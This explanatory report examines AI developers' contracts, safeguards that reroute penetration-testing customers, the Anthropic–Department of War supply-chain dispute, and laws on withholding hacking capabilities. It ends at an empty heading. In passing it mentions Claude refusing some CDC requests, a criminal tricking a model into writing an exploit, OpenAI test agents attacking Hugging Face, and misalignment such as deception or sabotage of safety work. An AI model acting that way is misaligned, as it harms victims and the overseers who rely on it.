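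Affected users with personal ChatGPT plans couldn't rely on OpenAI's services agreement either, because it covers business and developer products. European consumer law might help some of them. Under the EU's 2019 Digital Content Directive, a supplier that changes a digital service needs a valid reason stated in the contract. If the change harms the consumer more than slightly, the consumer can end the contract free of charge within 30 days. A hobbyist who looks for bugs could use this right, but someone who does it professionally probably isn't a consumer.

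### What a rerouted customer can claim

Suppose a penetration-testing firm signs a one-year contract with OpenAI in January, on the May 2025 terms, and commits to spend $120,000 in equal monthly payments. OpenAI updates its safeguards at the end of August, and a weaker model starts answering the firm's requests for exploits. The firm has paid $80,000 and still owes $40,000.

The firm's one directly relevant right under the agreement is to leave if an update "materially reduces the Services functionality". OpenAI must notify the customer of such an update, and the customer then has five business days to give 30 days' notice. OpenAI could argue that the service works as before for nearly everyone, and that the firm can apply for Daybreak Red. The firm could respond that it bought the service for penetration testing and can no longer use it for that. The wording is unclear on whether a reduction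 has to affect customers generally or whether it is enough that it affects the one complaining.

Leaving might not save the firm any money. When the agreement ends, the unpaid part of a minimum commitment becomes due immediately, unless the customer ended it "for cause". The right to leave after an update doesn't depend on OpenAI doing anything wrong, so on a literal reading the firm would owe the remaining $40,000 at once. The firm could point to another clause that lets customers cancel a commitment where the agreement specifically permits it. Because the two clauses support different answers, a firm like this should ask OpenAI to clarify them before signing.

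The firm would have a better argument that OpenAI broke its promise that the service would match its documentation in all material respects. If the documentation said that approved customers could use this model for penetration testing, rerouting an approved customer could be a breach. OpenAI would have 30 days after written notice to fix a material breach. If it failed, the firm could end the contract for cause without owing the $40,000. But if the documentation warned that security work might go to a weaker model, as it did for GPT-5.3-Codex, the service would be working as described. OpenAI also excludes alpha, preview and early-access features from its warranties, so the "alpha testers" of Astra's hacking abilities would have had little basis for this claim.

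The firm probably couldn't recover its largest losses. If it lost a $200,000 client because the weaker model missed a flaw, the agreement would exclude the lost profit unless OpenAI had been grossly negligent or had acted wilfully. Other damages couldn't normally exceed the $80,000 the firm had paid.

Under Anthropic's standard terms, the firm could leave at once but would have fewer grounds for a claim. Anthropic does not warrant that the service will match its documentation, and it offers customers no special right to leave after an update and no refund if they do leave. It also excludes liability for the cost of buying a substitute. The firm's best claim might be over its bill. Customers pay the published price for each model, so if Anthropic charged the Fable price for answers from Opus 4.8, the firm could ask for the difference.

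If the two sides couldn't settle a dispute within 45 days, an American firm would have to take Anthropic to private arbitration in San Francisco, and a European firm would have to do so in Dublin. Neither could join a class action, though either could ask a court for an injunction. For a claim worth a few thousand dollars, arbitration could easily cost more than the firm stood to gain.

General contract law gives the firm only a little more protection. California law, which governs Anthropic's contracts with American customers, requires both sides to act in good faith. But the state's Supreme Court held in *Carma Developers v. Marathon Development California* (1992) that this duty doesn't forbid what a contract expressly allows. The firm would need evidence that the developer had abused its discretion, for example by rerouting the firm to push it towards a more expensive product. An honest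 attempt to stop attackers wouldn't be bad faith just because it also caught a legitimate tester.

The firm would have a stronger case if a salesperson had lied to it. Anthropic's terms replace all earlier understandings, so a promise in a sales email doesn't become part of the contract. However, in *Riverisland Cold Storage v. Fresno-Madera Production Credit Association* (2013), California's Supreme Court allowed evidence of a fraudulent promise even though it contradicted the signed contract. The firm would have to show that the salesperson knew the promise was false or didn't intend to keep it. Advertising that hid the restrictions might also break US laws against deceptive business practices, but Anthropic and OpenAI publicly announce their main safeguards, so deception would be hard to prove.

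Britain's Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 probably doesn't cover Anthropic's contracts with British customers, because they are subject to Irish law. The Act generally doesn't apply when the parties have chosen foreign law, unless one side imposed the choice mainly to avoid the Act. Where it does apply, a standard term that lets a business provide something substantially different from what its customer reasonably expected must be reasonable, and a term that permits rerouting fits that description. Irish law has no equally broad test for contracts between businesses.

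The firm should therefore apply for trusted access before the contract starts and make the contract conditional on getting it. If the developer refuses, the firm loses some time but doesn't owe a year's fees.

### How lawyers want to redraft the terms

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone in response to the US export-control order, which gave customers a larger reason to reread their contracts. Bristows' *Anthropic suspends access to Fable and Mythos models* (2026), written by the British law firm three days later, notes that the order reportedly restricted the models to US nationals.

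Anthropic's terms probably allowed it to suspend service to an American customer with only American staff, even if the law didn't forbid Anthropic to serve that customer. Anthropic may suspend service if complying with the law would materially raise its costs, and checking every user's nationality overnight would certainly have been expensive.

Bristows cites a study by the Cloud Legal Project at Queen Mary University of London, which examined the standard terms of the main AI vendors. Many vendors can suspend service when the law requires it, and some can change their list of supported countries during the contract. Vendors often treat a government order as force majeure, an event outside a party's control that excuses it from performing, but the customer usually has to keep paying. Anthropic's force majeure clause excuses either side from failures caused by "circumstances beyond its reasonable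 control", so an order like the one in June would probably qualify.

Bristows suggests that customers take government orders out of the force majeure clause and deal with them separately. Customers can't expect a developer to break the law, but it could promise to give proper notice, try to overcome the disruption and resume service quickly. In June, a duty to try to overcome the disruption might have required Anthropic to look for a way to keep serving American customers whose staff it could verify.

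Bristows would also have the developer work out whether its model needs an export permit and obtain one if it does. The customer would promise to follow the permit's limits on who may use the model. Standard terms often make the customer promise to comply with export law instead, although the developer knows far more about its own model.

The proposed remedies are a right to leave without penalty if the main model becomes unavailable, and a lower fee if the service falls back to a weaker one. A fee reduction would suit the penetration-testing firm if the clause covered safeguard updates as well as government orders. The firm could keep using the weaker model for reports and code review and spend the savings on another tool for exploits. The contract would need to define what counts as a fallback, perhaps any month in which the weaker model answers more than a stated share of the firm's requests,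 as measured from the API logs.

In Bristows' experience, vendors will negotiate these terms when a deal is large or strategically important enough. A small security firm will probably have to accept the standard contract. Bristows advises every customer with a critical project to plan for losing access overnight. The small firm could do this by keeping a tested open-weight model on its own machines.

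## Can a government customer insist on unrestricted use?

A small security firm usually has to accept a developer's standard contract, but a government can write its own terms and refuse to buy on any others. In 2026 the US military demanded the right to use Claude for anything the law allows. Anthropic refused to permit two uses, and the government responded by trying to exclude the company from all federal and military work. Two federal courts then reached different results on whether the government may treat such a refusal as a security risk, partly because they applied different laws. Neither court decided whether the government could force a developer to supply a model without limits.

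### What the military could already do with Claude

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025, the Department of Defense, which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025, adopted Claude Gov. Anthropic supplies these models for national security work through other companies' platforms, and their terms were looser than the commercial ones. The usage policy in force in January 2026 permitted offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

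Anthropic had therefore already agreed to let the military do something its commercial policy forbids. Commercial customers need the owner's permission to break into a system, and a state hacking operation almost by definition lacks it. The military's terms let it attack other people's servers, while even a bank that wants an exploit for its own server has to pass Anthropic's vetting. This was a change from June 2024, when Anthropic first announced exceptions for government agencies but kept its ban on malicious cyber operations.

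Anthropic had few ways to enforce the limits that remained. Claude Gov's monitoring system gave each request a risk score but couldn't block any, and Anthropic could see neither the scores nor the requests. Once a model was running on the Department's systems, Anthropic couldn't alter it or switch it off. If Anthropic learned that the Department had broken the usage policy, it could complain of a breach of contract.

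Two uses remained forbidden throughout: mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system selects and attacks targets without a human decision.

### The demand and the deadline

In autumn 2025 the Department and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Department's AI platform. The Department said Anthropic would first have to accept an any-lawful-use clause, which lets a government customer use a model for anything the law allows. On 9 January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put such a clause in every Department contract for AI services.

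An any-lawful-use clause removes the developer's rules and leaves the law as the only limit. This matters most where legal limits are few or easy to change. The main US rules on autonomous weapons, for example, are in a Department directive that calls for appropriate human judgement over the use of force. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* notes that the Department must tell Congress within 30 days of changing the directive. It doesn't have to ask Congress first. If the Department loosened the directive, an any-lawful-use clause would automatically allow more, while a contractual ban on autonomous weapons would stay the same.

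Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, exchanged draft wording for three months. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could cause. On surveillance, he said AI makes things possible that existing law wasn't written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

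Two episodes added to the Department's distrust. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told the Department at a meeting on 4 December that it would have to call the company in real time for permission to cross one of the limits. Later, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Media reports in the court record, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), connect this with the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. The government has not identified anything Anthropic did to stop the use, and Amodei told the Department the company did not object to it. Michael still wrote that the episode made him doubt whether Anthropic's software would keep working.

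On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. He said that if it refused, the Department would declare it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with any federal agency. The Department might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He had repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier.

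### The sanctions

On the afternoon of the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that he was having Anthropic designated a supply-chain risk, a government finding that excludes a supplier's product from certain government systems and contracts. He also said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March.

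Hegseth's ban on other companies went much further than a designation. A manufacturer that sold engines to the army and used Claude to answer its customers' emails would have had to give up one or the other. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns, and one partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model on a non-military contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the sanctions, if they stood, would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised the ban on other companies.

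Some officials still treated Anthropic as a useful supplier. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreement. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Department, had begun using it.

### Why two courts reached different results

Hegseth had relied on two supply-chain laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. It filed both cases on 9 March. Lin ruled in one on 27 August. The D.C. Circuit ruled in the other, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), by two votes to one on 25 September.

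| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | An adversary | Any person |
| What that person might do | Sabotage the product, maliciously add functions or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage it, maliciously add functions, take data or otherwise "manipulate" it |
| What the law protects | National security systems | A wider range of government information technology |
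| Which court decided | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit, the only court allowed to review these decisions |
| Result for Anthropic | Won | Lost |

Under § 3252, Lin had to decide whether Anthropic was an adversary that might sabotage or subvert a military system. She read the law as aimed at covert attacks, such as malicious code hidden in a component. Anthropic had stated its limits openly and argued for them politely over months of emails. In her view, a supplier doesn't become a potential adversary of the United States by asking difficult questions or being stubborn about a contract.

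The definition in § 4713 doesn't include the word "adversary". Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean refusing to allow it. On this reading, Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse a task, and denies the Department a function when Claude then refuses. Katsas accepted that Anthropic meant well but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why". According to Bot Mutiny, the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law, so both rulings can be right about the statutes.

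The judges also emphasised different facts about the technology. Lin relied on undisputed evidence that Anthropic couldn't access a model once the Department had installed it, and that the Department and its cloud providers tested each new version first. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic had a back door and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, one whose inner workings people can't readily inspect.

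The D.C. Circuit replied that restrictions in Claude had more than once stopped government users from completing tasks. The example Lin describes is from 2025, when Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. It is weak evidence about military use, because the agency was using the commercial model and Anthropic worked with it to solve the problem. The majority's point about future versions is stronger, because the military will want newer models and Anthropic decides how to train each one. Testing reduces the risk that a new model will refuse an important task, but it can miss a refusal that occurs only in unusual circumstances.

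The two courts disagree more directly about free speech. Both accepted that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's public advocacy on AI safety, so they had to decide whether the government punished Anthropic for it. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) includes an extract in which Katsas notes that Anthropic had argued for limits since its founding. The Department still awarded it one of several contracts worth up to $200 million in July 2025, and kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay on the subject in January. It acted only after Anthropic refused the clause.

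Lin drew the opposite conclusion from the same events. Anthropic's military contracts had included its limits for two years, and in that time the Department gave the company a high-level security clearance. Nobody called Anthropic a supply-chain risk until the dispute reached the press. The sanctions came the day after Amodei publicly refused, and in the memorandum justifying the designation, Michael complained about Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

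The timing doesn't show whether the government was responding to the contract dispute or to criticism, because Amodei's statement of 26 February both rejected the contract term and criticised the government. The breadth of the sanctions is better evidence. A buyer that only wanted an unrestricted model could have stopped using Claude without telling an engine maker to stop using it for email. Lin was reviewing these wider measures, while the D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the exclusion under § 4713, which is closer to an ordinary purchasing decision. The government may well have excluded Claude from its own systems over the contract and attacked Anthropic's other business over Amodei's criticism.

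The courts also disagreed about whether Anthropic should have had a hearing first. Lin held that it should have, since the government hadn't shown any emergency. The D.C. Circuit thought the need for speed justified acting first, given that the Department then sent Anthropic its reasons on 19 March, received a reply and confirmed its decision on 3 June.

Even Lin held that the Department was free to choose its AI vendor, so Anthropic had no right to keep the contract. Her ruling struck down the government-wide ban, Hegseth's ban on other companies and the § 3252 designation. It couldn't remove the § 4713 exclusion, which still keeps Claude out of the Department's systems and contractors' work for it.

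### Henderson's dissent and the request for a rehearing

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, the dissenter in the D.C. Circuit, thought Anthropic fell outside § 4713 as well. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes her view that Congress was concerned with "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, but its account of the dissent agrees with Bot Mutiny's. (The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* describes the dissent as finding that Anthropic did fit the definition, which is evidently a mistake.)

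Henderson's argument depends on reading "manipulate" together with the words around it. If a sign at a courthouse door bans "guns, knives or other items", visitors understand that they can bring in an umbrella. Similarly, a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions suggests that "otherwise manipulate" refers to something underhand. But when Congress wrote § 4713 in 2018, it had the narrower wording of § 3252 to draw on. It replaced "adversary" with "any person" and "subvert" with "manipulate", so the majority can reasonably argue that Congress wanted a broader law.

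Henderson was more persuasive about the consequences. On the majority's reading, a contractor meets the definition if it is willing and able to enforce limits that the Department finds too restrictive. The next supplier would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk being called a national security threat. The statute still requires the Secretary to find that an exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. But the majority accepted his preference for a clean break over examining each contractor's uses of Claude, so that requirement may not restrain future secretaries much.

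Because Henderson found that the statute didn't authorise the exclusion, she didn't reach the free-speech question.

On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing en banc, by the court's full bench instead of a panel of three. Frazier (2026) argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, while Congress's own statements point to different threats. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, but the judges' disagreement also makes a rehearing more likely. The case was still open in mid-November. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was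 expected to appeal Lin's ruling too.

### Could the Defense Production Act compel an unrestricted model?

The government never carried out Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act. Congress passed the act in 1950, during the Korean War, so that the military could get what it needed from private industry. It lets the President require companies to accept defence orders and fill them before other customers' orders. A tank maker, for example, can use such an order to get steel ahead of a car maker. The act also lets the President allocate materials, services and facilities, and it makes wilfully disobeying an order a crime.

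The act would probably cover Claude as Anthropic already sold it. If the Department had ordered Claude Gov on the January 2026 terms, Anthropic would have had to fill that order first, even if other customers had to wait for computing capacity.

It is less clear that the government could order Claude without the two limits. The Commerce Department's rules let a supplier reject a priority order if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale, or if the order is for something it doesn't supply. Anthropic could make both arguments, because its military terms had always included the two bans. The government could reply that the limits aren't part of the product, because the model file is the same with or without them and Anthropic wouldn't have to build anything. It could also rely on its power to allocate services "upon such conditions" as the President considers necessary, or change the Commerce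 Department's rules.

An order to retrain Claude would be a bigger step. Deleting a contract clause doesn't stop a model from refusing requests it was trained to refuse. To remove those refusals, Anthropic would have to design, train and test a model it had never offered to anyone. The government might cite its use of the act in 2020 to order ventilators from General Motors, a car maker. But that case offers little support for forcing an unwilling firm to create a new product, because General Motors was already preparing to build ventilators with a specialist company.

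A court would probably want clear statutory authority for such an order. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the US Supreme Court blocked President Truman's seizure of steel mills during the Korean War because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power. The Defense Production Act gives the President some power over suppliers, so an order under it would have a stronger legal basis than Truman's seizure did. The government has a plausible argument for overriding a contractual limit and a weaker one for compelling new training. Anthropic could also object on free-speech grounds, especially to an order to retrain.

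The threat to use the act also weakened the government's case that Anthropic was dangerous. Using it would have meant treating Claude as essential to national defence, which Lin found hard to reconcile with a real fear that Anthropic would sabotage its own model.

### Is a usage limit a veto?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over military operations. After the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the § 4713 exclusion, acting Attorney General Todd Blanche said operational control belongs to the President and the Department, "not a tech company", as Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026), who works at the America First Policy Institute, makes a more measured version of the argument. He accepts that a company may criticise the government or turn down its business,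 but he objects to a supplier that takes the business and keeps control over lawful military uses, because commanders then can't be sure what its model will do.

This concern is reasonable even if the supplier is honest. Suppose Claude helps direct drones, and enemy jamming cuts the link to their human operators. A commander may need to know immediately whether letting the drones continue would count as lethal autonomous warfare. Phoning Anthropic for an exception, as Michael says the company proposed, would take too long. There is also the democratic argument that voters can remove a president who misuses a weapon but have no such power over Anthropic's management.

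Anthropic answers that it wasn't trying to approve individual operations. It set two limits in advance, which the Department could read before deciding whether to buy. A drone maker that won't sell armed drones doesn't control the air force, which can buy them elsewhere, and Hegseth told Amodei that the Department had many other vendors. "Veto" also exaggerates Anthropic's power, because the company couldn't see how the Department used an installed model or switch the model off. An openly stated limit also differs from sabotage because it gives the customer time to make other plans, which a saboteur tries to prevent.

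The effect of a company's refusal depends on how easily the military can replace its model. If several suppliers offer something equally good, a company that refuses one use loses a contract and the operation goes ahead, but if only one company has the necessary capability, its limits determine what the military can do. In February Hegseth called Claude's capabilities "exquisite", and both he and the President allowed up to six months to phase it out. The Department therefore had some reason to worry about depending on Anthropic. That was a reason to buy from several suppliers, but it didn't justify trying to cut Anthropic off from companies with no part in the dispute.

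Uncertainty about how a model will behave is a weaker reason for singling out Anthropic, because it applies to every supplier's models. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Katsas and Rao raised the unpredictability of AI at the May hearing, where Rao called the model "a fundamental black box". An any-lawful-use clause doesn't make a model more reliable, since it only stops the supplier from objecting to a use.

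### What other developers accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Department within hours of the government's break with Anthropic. It accepted use for all lawful purposes but said it had kept protections against domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Under the wording OpenAI published, its models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law or Department policy requires human control. OpenAI also said it would supply the models only through the cloud and keep its own safeguards running. After criticism, it added wording on the surveillance of Americans. In a leaked memo, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater".

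The two companies wanted different kinds of control. Anthropic wanted fixed bans but had no technical way to enforce them on Claude Gov. OpenAI accepted a ban on autonomous weapons that the Department could loosen by changing its own policy, but it kept safeguards that might block a request. If the Department rewrote its weapons directive, Anthropic's written ban would have stayed the same, while OpenAI would have had to rely on its safeguards.

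OpenAI's agreement may not fully protect it from the treatment Anthropic received. Under the D.C. Circuit's reading of "manipulate", a safeguard that blocks a task fits the definition of a supply-chain risk at least as well as a contract clause does. The government has no reason to use the law against OpenAI while it is satisfied with the service, but it could threaten to do so if the two had a dispute.

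xAI had reportedly accepted a lawful-use standard for classified work a few days before Anthropic's deadline, and Google reportedly agreed to similar terms in April. These deals reduced the practical effect of Anthropic's refusal, since the Department could turn to other leading models. They also made it harder for the next developer to insist on limits. Some employees of these companies disagreed with the government's approach, and a group from OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities.

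### What is known about sales for state hacking

None of the public disputes was about hacking, because Anthropic had already permitted it. Other developers' any-lawful-use clauses would generally permit it too. US law authorises the military to conduct cyber operations abroad, including secret ones, and the main federal anti-hacking statute exempts lawfully authorised intelligence and police activity. The US government can therefore lawfully break into a foreign ministry's network under US law, even though doing so is a crime in that country.

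Much less is public about what agencies do with these models. Anthropic's January terms allowed offensive operations, but that doesn't show that the military carried one out with Claude. The reports of the NSA using Mythos Preview are also ambiguous, because the agency both protects American networks and spies on foreign ones. The US government's early access to the hacking abilities of OpenAI's Astra is ambiguous too, because an exploit written to test a federal server might also work against a foreign one.

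The evidence is clearer that the military is buying AI from specialist firms for use in attacks. Forbes reported in November 2025 that US Cyber Command, which conducts the military's cyber operations, had given the start-up Twenty a contract worth up to $12.6 million. Twenty uses AI to automate hacking. A company like this can build on a hosted model if the developer allows it, or on an open-weight model without asking permission.

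Developers may not know much more than the public about how governments use their models. Anthropic can watch for misuse by a bank that buys Mythos, because it normally keeps records of the bank's requests. It couldn't monitor Claude Gov this way, so it couldn't have counted the military's hacking operations even if it had wanted to publish the number.

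## When must a developer withhold a capability?

A developer must withhold a hacking capability when a government lawfully orders it to, but the law rarely requires it otherwise. No US statute specifies which exploits an AI company may write for which customers. Companies commit to taking precautions in their own safety frameworks but can mostly choose which ones. California can fine a company for breaking a framework it has published, and the EU can order a dangerous model off its market. The US government went further in June 2026, when a letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to cut off all customers from two of its models within hours.

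### What developers have promised

A safety framework sets out how dangerous a model must be before its developer takes particular precautions. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rates a model "High" for cybersecurity if the model removes a bottleneck that keeps attackers from working at scale. It could do this by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by automatically finding and exploiting flaws useful to attackers.

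Before OpenAI releases a model rated High, it must protect the weights against theft and have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. Severe harm means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The framework lists trusted access as one possible safeguard, alongside monitoring and training against misuse. A High rating therefore doesn't require OpenAI to refuse the bank an exploit if its other precautions are good enough.

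OpenAI first applied the "High" rating to GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, as a precaution and without definitive evidence that the model met the threshold. It launched Trusted Access for Cyber at the same time. Astra later reached the next rating, "Critical", which requires safeguards during development as well as at release because a model that capable could do damage before any customer uses it.

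Anthropic's equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy. For years the policy had formal thresholds for biological and chemical weapons and for automated AI research, but listed cyber operations only as a subject for further investigation. When Anthropic limited the release of Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said the policy didn't require this. One of the most consequential decisions to withhold a hacking model was therefore at Anthropic's discretion.

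Developers can also rewrite these promises. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a commitment to unilaterally hold back a model if it couldn't meet its safety standards. OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first conclude that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change.

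### California's law on published promises

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers' safety promises some legal weight. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Such a company must publish a safety framework, follow it, and make no materially false statements about its compliance. It may change the framework but must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Only the state's attorney general can seek a fine.

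Within weeks, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for a model rated High in cybersecurity. The safeguards were meant to address misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving people or sabotaging safety work.

OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for a model that had both High cyber ability and the ability to work on its own for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked the second ability. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI had no definitive test for that ability and had relied on indirect evidence. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law, and the attorney general's office wouldn't say whether it was investigating.

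The complaint is somewhat persuasive, because a company that discovers an ambiguity after release can choose the reading that suits it. But even a successful case wouldn't create a general duty to withhold hacking abilities, because OpenAI could comply by adding the safeguards or by changing its framework before the next release.

SB 53 also covers only some cyberattacks. The frameworks must address catastrophic risks, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". If a criminal directed Claude step by step through an attack on a bank, the attack would therefore seem to fall outside this part of the definition, even if the losses passed $1 billion.

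New York's RAISE Act nearly went further by imposing a real duty to withhold. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden a large developer to deploy a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that removed the ban and brought the act close to SB 53. Pillsbury (2026), a law firm, notes that a bipartisan draft in Congress would temporarily override some state AI laws, so Congress might suspend even the duties that remain.

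### The EU's duty to reduce cyber risk

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, whether or not they have promised to. The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations belongs in this group. Publishing a model's weights doesn't exempt its developer.

The act contains little about hacking, but a code of practice from July 2025 lists "cyber offence" as one of four risks that every signatory must assess, and gives automated vulnerability discovery and exploit generation as examples. A signatory must decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable. If a model exceeds that level, the signatory must reduce the risk, restrict the model or keep it off the market. The code's examples of precautions include filtering requests and limiting access to vetted users, which Anthropic and OpenAI both do.

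Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the act and show in some other way that it has done so. The code leaves signatories considerable discretion because they set their own risk levels, but since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to check how they use that discretion. The Commission can demand documents, test a model, and require a developer to restrict or recall the model.

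| Law | In force | Main duty for a model that could help attackers | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Much the same, and report safety incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | Assess and reduce the risk, and restrict or recall the model if the Commission requires it | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

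### Liability for what customers do

Even when the law allows a developer to sell a capability, the risk of liability can lead the developer to withhold it. Suppose a criminal tricks Fable into writing an exploit and uses it to shut down a hospital's computers. The hospital could sue Anthropic for negligence, but it would have to prove that Anthropic failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the damage.

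If the victim of a cyberattack sued Anthropic because the attacker had used its model, Anthropic would argue that the attacker was responsible. US courts often hold that a defendant isn't liable for harm caused by someone else's deliberate crime, but not when the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. Anthropic has publicly warned that its models could help attackers, so it could hardly argue that the attack was unforeseeable. Its classifiers and monitoring would be its best evidence of reasonable care. A developer that sold the same capability without any safeguards would have a much weaker defense.

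The strength of a negligence claim also depends on the type of damage. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's Supreme Court rejected negligence claims from businesses whose only loss from a gas leak was income. Most cyberattacks cause financial losses, so many victims would face the same obstacle. A patient injured by an attack would have a better claim than a shop that lost a day's sales.

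It would also be hard to treat the developer as the criminal's accomplice. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that social media companies hadn't aided a terrorist group's attack merely by failing to keep the group off services that were open to everyone. A developer that knowingly helped a particular attacker would be easier to treat as an accomplice.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Individuals can claim for injury or destroyed personal data without proving negligence, though they must still prove the product was defective. The directive compensates only natural persons, so a hacked bank can't claim under it.

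The Los Angeles Times reported in November 2026 that California is suing OpenAI, alleging that inadequate safeguards led to the July attack on Hugging Face. The attackers were OpenAI's own test agents, so the suit won't resolve what a developer owes to people harmed by its customers.

### Customers the law already excludes

Some older laws require developers to refuse, whatever they think of the risk. US sanctions forbid American companies to serve listed people and groups, including North Korean hacking units. A company can owe a civil penalty even if it didn't know whom it was serving.

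Since 2022, the Commerce Department has also required licences for some exports of software specially designed to create, control or deliver intrusion tools. A general model such as Fable probably isn't specially designed for that. GPT-5.6-Cyber is more likely to be covered, because OpenAI trained it for security work that includes writing exploits. These rules concern particular foreign buyers and uses, so they wouldn't normally stop an American developer from helping an American bank.

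### The June 2026 order

In April 2026 Mythos Preview led the Trump administration to take a closer interest in models before their release. Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May but cancelled the event. PBS News' *Trump signs executive order* reports that he said he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. According to Lawfare, technology leaders had reportedly phoned to object, and one worry was that a voluntary review could become a licensing requirement.

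Under a revised order that Trump signed on 2 June, the national security agencies build a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities, and a developer may ask whether its unreleased model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* (Reddy, 2026) describes this as the first step of the system. The NSA administers the benchmark, according to *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (Ropes & Gray, 2026).

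If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government early access and then share the model with trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government can have access for up to 30 days before those partners do. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) notes that the May draft had allowed 90 days and that some in the industry wanted 14.

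Agencies had until 1 August to design the full framework. The order also directed the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to hack, according to *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026). That provision targets attackers and leaves developers free to decide what to sell.

The order expressly doesn't authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", so a developer could ignore the benchmark without breaking a rule. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the order still laid the groundwork for a mandatory system, because a licensing authority would need a way to measure when a model had become dangerous.

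### How the government took Fable and Mythos offline

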